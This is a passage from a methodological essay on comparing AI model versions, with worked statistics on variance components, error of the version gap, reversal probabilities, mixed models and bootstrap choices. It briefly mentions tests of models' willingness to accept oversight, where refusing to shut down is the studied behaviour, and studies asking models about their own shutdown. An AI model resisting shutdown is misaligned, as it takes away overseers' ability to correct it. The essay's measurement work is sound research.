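Running both versions on the same day does not remove the effect of the date from the difference between their scores. On the multiple-choice tests, a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the system message, or fixing it and reporting it. A fixed date makes a study easier to repeat but makes the result specific to that date, much as using a single prompt makes it specific to that prompt. If the system message will include a date when people use the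 model, it is better to spread several dates across the grid. When the provider inserts the date, collecting responses over several days achieves this.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a much larger change. A program chose among 11 ways of prompting a model and learned which to prefer from GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. Liu measured how much earlier practice on text tasks changed the preferences the program then formed on visual tasks. The coefficient for this effect averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June, under the same identifier (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), it was exactly zero in all eight. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

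Another explanation is that the calls went through a reseller's proxy, which could have failed or passed them to a different model. If the program received no usable verdicts and left its preferences where they started, the coefficient would be exactly zero. Liu discards another GPT-4o result, which also consisted of zeros, as a data artefact. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 through a different service, the effect returned, averaging 1.25 over five repetitions. OpenAI may have silently updated the model and soon reversed the change, but a fault in the proxy is at least as likely. The raw responses from June would probably show which happened.

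### Settings that change along with the version

The default effort can change between versions, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5, so the evaluator should state the effort level in every request. However, the same label may produce different amounts of reasoning across models. In Huang's data, the low setting produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls to Claude Sonnet 5 and on 60.5% of calls to GPT-5.6-Luna.

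That matters because reasoning can change scores a lot. When "yes" came first, swapping "approve" for "oppose" had an effect of −0.91 on Sonnet 4.5's answers with thinking off, and −0.22 with a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens. The evaluator should log the reasoning tokens that each version used and, if money allows, run both versions at two or more effort levels. Comparing each version at its own default is also legitimate, since that is what many customers get, but the claim is then about the release as shipped, including the change in effort.

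Client software is easy to overlook. Huang intercepted the requests that command-line clients for programmers send. By default, Claude's client wrapped a test question in a 17,766-character system message about software engineering and described 30 tools to the model. At its minimum settings it still added about 500 characters. When Huang compared replies collected through a client with replies from direct calls, the share of readable answers differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. (The two collections also took place at different times, so the client may not deserve all the blame.)

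Huang advises calling the model directly, or at least recording what the client sends, and never using such a client in its default configuration. Claude Code also has its own model aliases and effort levels, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, so an evaluator who needs Claude Code should log its version and settings.

The default system message of a product can change on the same day as the model. If the evaluator has both the old and new messages, crossing them with the versions separates the two changes. Here are some invented warmth scores:

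| | Old system message | New system message |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Version B | 6.3 | 5.4 |

A comparison of the product before and after the upgrade uses only the 6.4 and the 5.4, and shows a drop of 1.0. In the full table, 0.9 of that drop is attributable to the message and 0.1 to the version.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some cells will have no usable score, and dropping them can distort the comparison between versions. Suppose version A scores 7, 6 and 3 for warmth on three scenarios, while version B scores 7 and 6 and refuses the third. Averaging the available scores gives A 5.3 and B 6.5, so B looks warmer by 1.2 points, although the two scored the same on the scenarios they both answered.

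Dropping the third scenario for both versions removes that bias, but the claim no longer covers that scenario. A better approach is to treat the refusal as an outcome and report each version's refusal rate next to the gap on the prompts that both answered. The evaluator can also work out how much the missing score could matter. If it were 0, version B would be 1.0 point colder than A, and if it were 10, B would be 2.3 points warmer. When the refusal is a written reply, the judge can score it, since people can decline warmly or coldly. In a test of willingness to accept oversight, a refusal to shut down is the behaviour under study.

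Refusals tend to cluster, which makes dropping them more harmful. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 6,064 forced-choice questions about the two veterinary dilemmas, while GPT-5.6-Luna refused nothing. Refusals also depend on settings. Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate those dilemmas with thinking off or at low effort, but none with a fixed thinking budget. Huang recorded the refusals and based the main results on the other 18 dilemmas, which is fair as long as the claim is only about those 18.

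Unreadable answers can cause the same bias, even when the cause is trivial. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 gave 2,400 answers that Huang's software could not read, about a third of one set. In 2,399 of them, the model had put the answer in bold or similar emphasis with a full stop inside the markers. The software could read 78% of answers to one form of the question but 44% to another. With the unreadable answers missing, the difference between maximum effort and thinking off was 0.06, and its confidence interval included zero. Reading the answers more leniently raised the difference to 0.14, and the interval no longer included zero. Before calculating any scores, the evaluator should check a sample of the answers the software could not read from each version. If a call instead failed on the network and returned no reply, the evaluator can send it again and log the failure.

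Most of these faults show up in the log, especially if the evaluator repeats a few cells at the start, middle and end of collection.

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Repeated cells give different average scores at the start and end | The service changed during collection |
| Long replies are identical word for word at a normal temperature | Something returned a stored reply instead of a new run |
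| The model name in the response differs from the one requested, or changes partway | An alias or a proxy chose the model |
| The model knows today's date, or input token counts jump for the same prompt | The provider or client adds hidden text |
| Reasoning token counts differ sharply at the same effort setting | The versions interpret the setting differently |
| Every repetition gives exactly the same score, such as zero | Calls or the scoring program failed |
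| One version has fewer scored cells, mostly on a few prompts | The analysis dropped refusals |
| Unreadable answers are clear to a human reader | The scoring program is too strict about format |
| The judge gives old replies new scores | The judge changed |

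## Splitting the variance and comparing the version gap with its error

Once the replies have passed these checks, each row of the data holds a warmth score and four labels: version, prompt, system message and run. The analysis treats the score as a sum of effects. For version v, prompt p, system message s and run r:

score = grand mean + v + p + s + vp + vs + ps + vps + run

The grand mean is the average over everything. Each single letter is a main effect, the average number of points that a particular version, prompt or system message adds or subtracts. The pairs of letters are two-way interactions, and vps is the three-way interaction, a shift specific to one combination of version, prompt and system message. Run noise is the chance variation between runs.

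The table takes apart two invented replies to the rejected job applicant at the bank's help desk. Warmth now runs from 0 to 100.

| Effect | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Version | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Prompt | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| System message | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Prompt × system message | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Version × prompt | +1 | −3 | −4 |
| Version × system message | −2 | +1 | +3 |
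| Version × prompt × system message | −2 | +3 | +5 |
| Run noise | −2 | +4 | +6 |
| Score | 56 | 62 | +6 |

Version B scores 4 points lower than A on warmth overall, but 6 points higher in this cell. An evaluator sees only the scores of 56 and 62, and can't recover the separate effects behind them. With enough scores, though, an analyst can estimate the variance of each kind of effect, called its variance component. The worked example in this section uses the following components.

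| Component | Variance | Behaviour that contributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| v | 4 | B is a little colder than A on average |
| p | 36 | Every version is warmer to a grieving user than to one asking about a tax deadline |
| s | 25 | Every version is cooler at the bank's help desk |
| vp | 9 | B is colder than A to job applicants and warmer to new parents |
| vs | 6 | The bank's message cools A more than it cools B |
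| ps | 4 | Every version is unusually gentle about a failed exam in the homework app |
| vps | 14 | B turns curt when a grieving customer writes to the bank, and nowhere else |
| run | 50 | One reply opens with condolences, and the next reply to the same request with a list |

The variance components add up to 148, the variance of a single score when version, prompt, system message and run are all drawn at random. The run component is 50, so the scores of repeated replies to one request have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

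Some analysts fit only the main effects, which leaves the interactions in the residual. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) does this for scores that vary with brand, language, provider and prompt, and warns against describing the residual as pure repeat noise. With the warmth components, the residual would be 83, of which 33 is interaction. A small main effect of prompt also doesn't prove that prompts are harmless, because prompts can still interact with other factors. *Knowledge without Wisdom* bases its conclusion that prompting strategy mattered little on the whole decomposition, including the interactions between prompts and language models.

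### The error in a comparison

To compare the versions, the evaluator averages each one's scores over the same grid of n_p prompts, n_s system messages and n_r runs per cell. Averaging reduces an effect only as far as the grid contains separate draws of it. B's coldness to job applicants is one draw of vp. It is present in every cell with that prompt, under all the system messages and in all the runs, so only additional prompts can dilute it. By the same reasoning, only additional system messages can dilute vs. The three-way interaction has a new draw in every cell, and run noise has a new draw in every reply. Adding up what remains gives the relative error variance of a version's mean:

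relative error = var(vp)/n_p + var(vs)/n_s + var(vps)/(n_p × n_s) + var(run)/(n_p × n_s × n_r)

The formula has the same form as the one in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter for models, test items and raters, with system messages in place of raters. For 20 prompts, 5 system messages and 1 run per cell:

relative error = 9/20 + 6/5 + 14/100 + 50/100 = 0.45 + 1.20 + 0.14 + 0.50 = 2.29

More than half of this comes from the interaction between version and system message. That component is only 6, but it is averaged over just five system messages. Run noise, the largest component, contributes 0.50. The same pattern appears in real data. In Messing's safety ratings, from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, run noise was large for a single item but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall average.

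(An evaluator who still has to estimate the components needs the two runs per cell of the 400-reply grid, although the second run lowers the relative error only to 2.04.)

The version gap is the difference between two such means, and each mean brings its own error, so the variance of the gap is twice the relative error:

standard error of the gap = √(2 × 2.29) = 2.14

If B scores 4 points below A, the gap is 1.87 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 0.2. Correcting for having only five system messages would widen the interval.

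Judd and colleagues derive the same standard error for two fixed conditions crossed with participants and stimuli. Only the interactions with condition and the residual contribute to it. Their formulas code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their two-way interaction variances are half the size of the ones here.

The formula also extends the earlier one for a study with a single system message, where τ² was the variance of the version gap across prompts. In the notation used here, τ² is 2 × (var(vp) + var(vps)), or 46. It doesn't include the version × system-message effect, because with one system message that effect adds the same amount to the measured gap for every prompt.

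### When the main effects come back

In the table of two replies, the prompt, the system message and their interaction add nothing to the last column. Both versions answered the same applicant at the same bank, so these effects cancel out of the gap, however large they are.

They come back when someone reads a version's score on its own. Suppose a company requires a warmth of at least 60 and version B scores 63. A different set of prompts and system messages might have been harder on every version, so the error now includes their main effects:

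absolute error = relative error + var(p)/n_p + var(s)/n_s + var(ps)/(n_p × n_s)

absolute error = 2.29 + 1.80 + 5.00 + 0.04 = 9.13

The square root is 3.0, so version B is only about one standard error above the requirement. Most of the absolute error comes from the system messages, because five give only a rough estimate of how warm the model is across all the products operators build with it.

If each version had its own prompts and system messages, their main effects would also add to the error of the gap. The standard error would then be √(2 × 9.13), or 4.27, which is larger than a 4-point gap. For a programming test of 164 problems and models that solve about half of them, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and 8 in a paired comparison, which subtracts the two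 models' scores problem by problem. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Averaging helps that much because, in most of the comparisons Wang examined, the noise from repeated answers was larger than the noise from the choice of questions. But Wang's decomposition includes only these two sources of noise, so it leaves out the version × system-message effect.

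### Two coefficients

Dividing the version component by itself plus the error gives the two reliability figures of generalizability theory:

generalizability coefficient = var(v) / (var(v) + relative error) = 4/6.29 = 0.64

dependability coefficient = var(v) / (var(v) + absolute error) = 4/13.13 = 0.30

The generalizability coefficient applies to comparisons between versions tested under the same conditions. If an evaluator scored many releases twice, with new prompts and system messages each time, the two sets of version means would correlate at about 0.64. The dependability coefficient applies to a version's score interpreted on its own, so the same study can be passable for ranking versions but poor for certifying one of them.

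Publications do not always make clear which coefficient they report. The coefficient function in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), part of a software package for AI measurement, returns the absolute coefficient unless the user asks for the relative one. An evaluator who used this default to compare versions would understate how well the study ranks them. A more important limitation than the default is that the function has terms for items and repeated trials but none for system messages.

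Suppose the evaluator uses only the bank's system message, with 20 prompts and one run of each. Versions then differ for two reasons that the data cannot separate: their general warmth (4) and their particular response to the bank's message (6). The software counts all 10 as version variance. The error is (9 + 14)/20 from the interactions with prompts plus 50/20 from runs, or 3.65, so the coefficient is 10/13.65, or 0.73. This is correct for claims about the bank, as it was for Jones and his three essay topics. For a claim about version B across operators, the 6 counts as error and the coefficient is 4/13.65, or 0.29. The single-message study therefore looks more reliable than the study with five system messages (0.73 against 0.64), although it is much worse for the broader claim.

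The coefficients also depend on which versions are in the comparison. The version component of 4 means that the releases' universe scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the evaluator added rival companies' models and this component rose to 40, the generalizability coefficient would rise to 0.95 with no change in the measurement. A warmth test that separates very different models well may still fail to separate one release from the next. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's simulated leaderboard, too, most of the reshuffling happens among models of similar ability. For a decision about two named versions, the gap and its standard error are more useful than either coefficient because they require no assumption about other releases.

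The Spearman-Brown formula, the classical rule for lengthening a test, is also unsafe for projecting a coefficient. Under the formula, doubling the prompts from 20 to 40 would raise the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.78. The actual figure is 0.70, because more prompts do not reduce the 1.20 from system messages. Brennan gives the same warning with an essay example, in which doubling the topics from three to six gives 0.82 rather than the formula's 0.85 because the error from raters does not change.

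### Scenarios and wordings

So far we have treated each prompt as a separate draw. But evaluators often write a few scenarios and word each one several ways, so the prompts come in groups. For example, if four prompts report a lost job in different words, a version that responds coldly to one will probably respond coldly to the others.

Splitting the prompt into a scenario c and a wording w within that scenario splits every term that contained p. The relative error becomes:

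var(vc)/n_c + var(vw)/(n_c × n_w) + var(vs)/n_s + var(vcs)/(n_c × n_s) + var(vws)/(n_c × n_w × n_s) + var(run)/(n_c × n_w × n_s × n_r)

Here n_c is the number of scenarios and n_w is the number of wordings per scenario. Suppose scenarios contribute 7 of the 9 for version × prompt and wordings contribute 2, while scenarios contribute 10 of the 14 for the three-way interaction and wordings contribute 4. The evaluator still has 20 prompts and 5 system messages.

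| Arrangement of the 20 prompts | Relative error | Standard error of the gap | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 1 wording each | 2.29 | 2.14 | 0.64 |
| 5 scenarios, 4 wordings each | 3.64 | 2.70 | 0.52 |

The original formula would give 2.14 for both, because it counts 20 prompts either way. The difference would be small if the versions responded similarly to scenarios and differed mainly in their responses to phrasing.

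Both rows assume that every scenario has its own wordings, nested within it. An evaluator could instead write each scenario in the same four styles, such as terse, chatty, formal and misspelt. If version B does worse with terse users, the effect then appears in every scenario, and only adding styles shrinks the version × style term. Brennan's essay test has a similar contrast. The generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 when the same two raters mark all three topics to 0.76 when each topic has its own pair, because the individual preferences of six raters average out more than those of two.

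Using a single variance for all wordings is also an approximation, since the paraphrases are nearly identical in some scenarios and more varied in others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) raises the same issue for reading passages with several questions each, some of which are highly redundant. It suggests also calculating the error directly from the clustered data, which doesn't assume a common variance, and checking whether the two methods agree on held-out data.

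### A hundred pairs that are not independent

A simpler way to analyse the grid is to subtract A's score from B's in each of the 100 cells, then compare the mean difference with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by 10. This is a paired t-test, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that for two models it gives the same result as a one-way repeated-measures analysis of variance. It is a good method for a benchmark of 100 unrelated questions.

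However, the cells of the grid are not independent. Twenty of them share the bank's system message, and if that message lowers A's warmth more than B's, all twenty differences shift in B's favour. The difference in a single cell has a variance of 2 × (9 + 6 + 14 + 50), or 158. Treating the 100 differences as independent gives a standard error of about √(158/100), or 1.26. This calculation wrongly divides the version × system-message component by 100 when there are only 5 system messages, and the version × prompt component by 100 when there are only 20 prompts.

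| Data from each version | Error the analyst counts | Standard error | Ratio for a 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts × 5 system messages × 1 run | 100 independent pairs | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| 20 prompts × 5 system messages × 1 run | All four terms | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| 1 prompt × 1 system message × 100 runs | Run noise only | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 prompt × 1 system message × 100 runs | All four terms | 7.7 | 0.5 |

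Every row uses 100 replies per version and the same 4-point gap. The gap is four standard errors or half of one, depending on how the evaluator collected and analysed the replies. If the two versions were equally warm, the paired test would still give a significant result about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Adding prompts makes the paired test worse. With 200 prompts and the same 5 system messages, its standard error falls to 0.40, while the correct standard error falls only to 1.62. Its 95% interval contains the true gap about 37% of the time, down from about 75% with 20 prompts. Messing reports the same pattern with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The coverage of the usual interval drops as the number of items grows. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the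 warmth grid with 20 prompts, the paired test's standard error is 41% too small.

Messing's corrected interval is too wide for an evaluator who cares only about a fixed panel of judges, because it allows for new judge models and temperatures. In simulations, it contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time. Likewise, for a bank that asks only about one standard complaint under its own system message, the right error is 1.0 rather than 7.7.

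### What it means for the spread to swamp the gap

Saying that the difference between two versions disappears in the spread can mean at least three things, and the warmth example gives a different answer for each.

They may mean that version accounts for a **small share of the total variance**. Here the share is 4/148, or 2.7%. *AMEL* (2026), which studied how earlier messages in a conversation bias a model's later judgments, reports a similar figure from real data. Across 12 models, the model accounted for 2.6% of the variance in bias scores, the item for 6.6%, and the residual for the rest. *AMEL* concludes that the choice of items mattered more to an individual score than the choice of model.

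Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in an individual turn at bat in major-league baseball comes from differences in the batters' skill. Major-league batting averages centre on about 0.270, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. The variance due to skill is therefore about 0.025², and the total variance of a hit-or-miss outcome is about 0.270 × 0.730. Dividing the first by the second gives about a third of 1%. Abelson put the question to staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

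Skill still matters in baseball because a batter comes to the plate hundreds of times. By Abelson's figures, skill accounts for about 61% of the variance in batting averages over 500 turns at bat. The same applies to yes-or-no behaviour in language models. If version A admits its errors in 60% of runs and version B in 50%, version accounts for only 1% of the variance in single outcomes, but a developer whose model answers millions of people would want to know about the difference.

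A second possible meaning is that the gap is **small relative to its standard error**, so the study can't establish it. In the warmth grid, the gap is 1.87 times its standard error, which is borderline. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows that whether a gap is significant can depend on the claim. When NIST compared models on a graduate-level science test, some pairs could differ significantly on the test's own questions but not on the wider set of similar questions.

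Version can account for a small share of the variance even when the gap between versions is large relative to its standard error. Suppose the evaluator replaces some prompts with more extreme ones, so that the variance of the prompt main effect rises from 36 to 360 and nothing else changes. Version's share of the total drops from 2.7% to 0.8%, but the standard error of the gap is still 2.14, because both versions answer the same prompts and the main effect cancels. Using more prompts and system messages reduces the standard error without changing version's share. With the original variances but 200 prompts and 50 system messages, the standard error would be 0.59 and the 4-point gap would be nearly seven times its standard error, while version would still account for 2.7% of the variance in single scores.

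Judd and colleagues separate the two ideas with two effect sizes. The general effect size divides the gap by the standard deviation from all sources within a condition. For the warmth example that is 4/√144, or 0.33, which most psychologists would call small. The operative effect size divides the gap by the standard deviation from only the components that contribute to the gap's standard error. A reader given only the general effect size can't tell whether the study could detect the gap.

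The remaining meaning is that the **order often reverses in a new context**. B may be colder overall and still be the warmer version for a particular user of a particular product. Suppose the true gap is 4 points and the interactions follow a normal distribution. Over all pairings of a prompt with a system message, with run noise averaged away, the gap then has a mean of 4 in A's favour and a standard deviation of √(2 × (9 + 6 + 14)), or 7.6. The reversal probability is the part of that distribution on the wrong side of zero:

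reversal probability = Φ(−4/7.6) = Φ(−0.53) = 0.30

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. So B is the warmer version in about 30% of pairings. This percentage depends on what counts as a new context.

| New context | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that B is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Another system message, averaged over prompts | 3.5 | 12% |
| Another prompt, averaged over system messages | 4.2 | 17% |
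| Another pairing of prompt and system message | 7.6 | 30% |
| One reply from each version in such a pairing | 12.6 | 38% |

Plant breeders have long needed this number, since a farmer wants to know how likely a new variety is to do better in the field where it will grow. The title of Eskridge and Mumm (1992), in *Choosing plant cultivars based on the probability of outperforming a check*, states the idea, a check being the standard variety used for comparison. *Assessing the Impact of Yield Plasticity on Hybrid Performance in Maize* explains why breeders look beyond the size of an interaction: interactions that change the ranking of two hybrids affect selection more than those that leave it intact. Among its maize hybrids, 14.6% of pairs were predicted to swap places between the lowest-yielding and the highest-yielding of 31 environments. (That figure compares two extreme environments using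 fitted trend lines, so it is not directly comparable with the 30% here.)

The same distinction applies to versions. If B is 2 points colder than A in the homework app and 6 points colder at the bank, version interacts with system message, but A is warmer in both. A variance component alone does not distinguish this from a case where the order flips. The reversal probability does, because it also depends on the size of the average gap.

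A larger study would estimate the reversal probability more precisely but would not lower it. The evaluator needs that precision because the grid leaves the true gap uncertain. B would be the warmer version in only 14% of pairings if it is colder by 8.2 points, the far end of the 95% interval, and in about 50% if the versions are practically equal, as at the other end. Uncertainty in the variance components would widen that range.

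The calculation also assumes that both versions respond to context equally strongly. That may be false if, for example, the developer trained B to follow system messages more closely. *ProbBreed*, a tool for judging crop varieties from trials in several environments, separately calculates the probability that one variety's interaction effects vary less than another's. It does this by counting how often that happens in simulated draws from the fitted model. With enough system messages, an evaluator could do the same for model versions.

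For an operator, the 12% in the table is the most relevant figure. If the true gap is 4 points, about one operator in eight would find B warmer after averaging over prompts. An operator can check whether it is one of them by running both versions under its own system message.

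## Estimating the components from real data

The warmth example used invented variances, but a real evaluator has only the 400 scores and must estimate the variances from them. Analysis of variance does this with simple arithmetic, but only if the grid is complete. Restricted maximum likelihood also works when some scores are missing, which makes it the usual choice. A Bayesian model takes more work but gives an interval for every component and for anything calculated from the components, which is most useful when the study has few system messages.

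### Solving the mean squares

Analysis of variance calculates a mean square for each source of variation. For versions, this is the variance of the version averages multiplied by the number of scores behind each average. With n_p prompts, n_s system messages and n_r runs per cell, its expected value is:

expected mean square for version = var(run) + n_r × var(vps) + n_s × n_r × var(vp) + n_p × n_r × var(vs) + n_p × n_s × n_r × var(v)

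Each variance is multiplied by the number of scores that share one draw of its effect. With 20 prompts, 5 system messages and 2 runs, all 200 of a version's scores share its general warmth, 40 share the version-specific effect of the bank's system message, and 10 share the version-specific effect of the job applicant's prompt. The other mean squares contain fewer terms.

| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value | Warmth grid |
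|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | run + 2 vps + 10 vp + 40 vs + 200 v | 1,208 |
| Version × prompt | 19 | run + 2 vps + 10 vp | 168 |
| Version × system message | 4 | run + 2 vps + 40 vs | 318 |
| Version × prompt × system message | 76 | run + 2 vps | 78 |
| Runs within cells | 200 | run | 50 |

To isolate the version component, the analyst subtracts the two-way mean squares from the version mean square. That removes run noise and the three-way interaction twice, so the analyst adds the three-way mean square back once:

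var(v) = (1,208 − 168 − 318 + 78) / 200 = 4

The same method, called the method of moments, estimates the version × system-message component as (318 − 78)/40 = 6. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes this method as requiring the least computation but also as the crudest, because it uses only these summaries of the data.

Observed mean squares will differ from their expected values. With two versions, the version mean square is 100 times the squared gap. A 4-point gap therefore gives 1,600 rather than the expected 1,208, and the estimate of var(v) becomes 5.96.

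### Fitting a mixed-effects model

The arithmetic needs a score in every cell. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, using five question formats. Of the 3,000 cells, 158 could not be scored. A complete grid required dropping three of the eight models, including Claude, which removed 37.5% of the cells.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) can use an incomplete grid. It removes the fixed effects, then searches for the variances that make the remaining variation in the scores most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variances because it treats the estimated version means as exact. REML corrects for this in the same way that a sample variance divides by n − 1 instead of n. In a complete grid, REML and analysis of variance give the same estimates, provided that none falls below zero.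 *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports this agreement for a design in which every model scored every text.

In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the formula for the warmth grid is:

```
score ~ version +
  (1 | prompt) + (1 | sysmsg) + (1 | prompt:sysmsg) +
  (1 | version:prompt) + (1 | version:sysmsg) +
  (1 | version:prompt:sysmsg)
```

Version is a fixed effect, so it is outside the brackets, and its coefficient is the version gap. Each bracketed term gives every prompt, system message or combination its own random shift, and the software estimates the variance of those shifts. The residual is run noise. With one run per cell, the last term duplicates the residual and has to be removed. If each scenario has several wordings, every term containing prompt becomes two terms, one for the scenario and one for the wording within it.

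Many analysts include only the random effects `(1 | prompt) + (1 | sysmsg)`. In the warmth grid, that shorter formula would give a standard error of about 0.86 for the gap instead of the correct 2.02, because it leaves the interactions in the residual and averages them over all 200 replies per version.

Missing scores can bias REML estimates, because REML assumes that a missing score would have been about what the other scores predict. A version's refusals may well break that assumption.

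### Too few versions and system messages

The precision of a variance estimate depends on its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent differences used to compute it. Two versions give only one degree of freedom. If B scores 4 points below A, the 95% interval for the version variance runs from 0 to about 8,000, even if the analyst treats the other mean squares as exact. The upper limit corresponds to a standard deviation between releases of about 90 points on a 100-point scale, so the estimate is useless.

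Even with many more versions, the estimate of the variance between them can be imprecise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* compared 42 systems, and the uncertainty in its system variance exceeded 100% of the estimate. Its estimate of the smallest detectable difference between two systems was precise to about 7%, because that calculation does not use the system variance. This is another reason to treat version as fixed and report the gap between versions.

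But the standard error of the gap is itself an estimate, and most of it comes from the version × system-message term, which has only (2 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom. With two runs per cell, the 4-point gap is 1.98 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. That threshold assumes a known standard error. With an estimated one, the correct multiplier comes from the t distribution and is larger.

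Satterthwaite's approximation combines the mean squares behind the standard error into one effective number of degrees of freedom:

df = (168 + 318 − 78)² / (168²/19 + 318²/4 + 78²/76) = 6.2

With 6.2 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.43 instead of 1.96. The interval for the gap widens from [−8.0, −0.04] to [−8.9, 0.9], and the p-value rises from 0.048 to about 0.09. An evaluator who used 1.96 for every study with this design would find a difference between equally warm versions almost 10% of the time.

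The Kenward-Roger correction also adjusts the standard error for uncertainty in the variance components, and is safer for small or unbalanced grids. The R package lmerTest provides both corrections for lme4 models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses a multiplier of 1.96 for its large grid but recommends a t multiplier for small ones.

Adding prompts can't solve this, because it shrinks the other sources of error until the version × system-message term dominates and the degrees of freedom fall towards 4. With only two system messages, the grid would have about 1.2 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 8. Running older versions through the same grid does help: six versions would give the interaction 20 degrees of freedom, provided system messages affect the older ones about as strongly as they affect A and B.

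### Estimates of zero or below

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative value, which is impossible for a true variance. With two versions, the estimate of var(v) is half the squared gap between them minus the relative error of 2.04, so any gap smaller than about 2 points gives a negative estimate. Even if the true version variance were 4, this would happen in about 44% of studies.

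REML stops at zero instead, and lme4 then warns of a "singular fit". A zero is most worrying for the version × system-message component. Its true value in the example is 6, but about 9% of grids like this one would give an estimate of zero or less. In those cases, the standard error of the gap would typically fall from 2.02 to about 1.30, so the 4-point gap would appear to be about three standard errors from zero. The degrees of freedom would also rise, making the result look even more secure.

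Researchers disagree about how to interpret such estimates. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports a variance of 0.000 between repeated generations for the Gemini and Claude models it tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. It explains that the raw estimates can be negative and concludes that this variation is negligible relative to the residual. Hung takes a zero to mean only that the design could not separate the component from noise. Hung's interpretation is the better default, because a small study can produce an estimate of zero even when the component matters.

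*Ask Which, Not How Good* sets negative variance estimates to zero when it reports variance shares but keeps them negative when it calculates the standard error. Keeping them avoids bias over many studies, but in a single study a negative value makes the error look smaller than a zero would. An evaluator with one grid should recalculate the standard error with a plausible positive value in place of the negative estimate, perhaps from an earlier grid, and report whether the conclusion changes.

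The evaluator also should not drop a component because a test fails to show that it differs from zero. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the usual reference distribution for a likelihood-ratio test is wrong here because a variance cannot be less than zero. The resulting p-value is twice as large as it should be. Even a corrected test has little power with five system messages.

### Bayesian estimates

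A Bayesian hierarchical model starts with a prior distribution for each component, which describes the values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The software combines the priors with the scores and takes thousands of draws from the resulting posterior distribution. Each draw contains a value for every component, so the analyst can calculate a generalizability coefficient or a reversal probability from each one and use the middle 95% of the results as an interval. *Knowledge without Wisdom* obtains intervals for its reliability coefficients this way. The components cannot be negative, and a poorly measured component has a wide interval rather than a misleading estimate of zero.

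Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software package of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. By default, the software runs four separate sequences of draws, and the analyst checks that they agree before using the results. One example combines 1,257 answers to coding questions, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% right, with 6,768 answers to reasoning questions, of which it got 84% right. Pooling the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance about halfway between the two subjects. (Averaging the two percentages would do the same, as the paper concedes, but would not give a reliable standard error.)

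Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Using ordinary t-tests, they found GPT-4o ahead on two of them. Using the hierarchical model, they found similar differences with wider intervals. On large, fairly clean datasets, the choice of method may therefore not change which model scores higher.

The choice of prior matters more when there are only five system messages. *HiBayES* gives several standard deviations on the log-odds scale a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. This puts 95% of the prior probability below 0.2, which is about 5 percentage points for a behaviour that occurs half the time. Thousands of answers can override such a prior, but five system messages may not. An evaluator who copied it could therefore pull the estimated version × system-message component towards zero even if the data don't support a small value. The remedy is to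 fit the model with a wider prior as well and report both results.

I would also avoid the framework's rule for equivalence, which treats two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A barely tested version has a wide interval, so it would often count as equivalent to a well-tested one. It is better to calculate the gap between the two versions in every draw and see how often it falls within a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points. This also uses the fact that both versions answered the same prompts.

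### What to resample and what to simulate

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data with replacement and repeating the analysis on each new dataset. The estimate depends on which units the analyst resamples. The table gives the average standard error of the warmth gap that each choice would produce.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Replies within each cell | about 0.5 |
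| Replies within each version | about 1.2 |
| Whole prompts, with all their replies | about 1.3 |
| Correct value for new prompts, system messages and runs | 2.0 |

Redrawing single replies breaks up the groups that share a prompt, so the analyst should redraw whole prompts and keep both versions' replies to each. *The Dice Roll Method* follows the same principle, drawing whole combinations of model and prompt 2,000 times. But redrawing prompts leaves the five system messages unchanged and misses the largest source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found the same problem with judge models, where intervals based on redrawing only the test items were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

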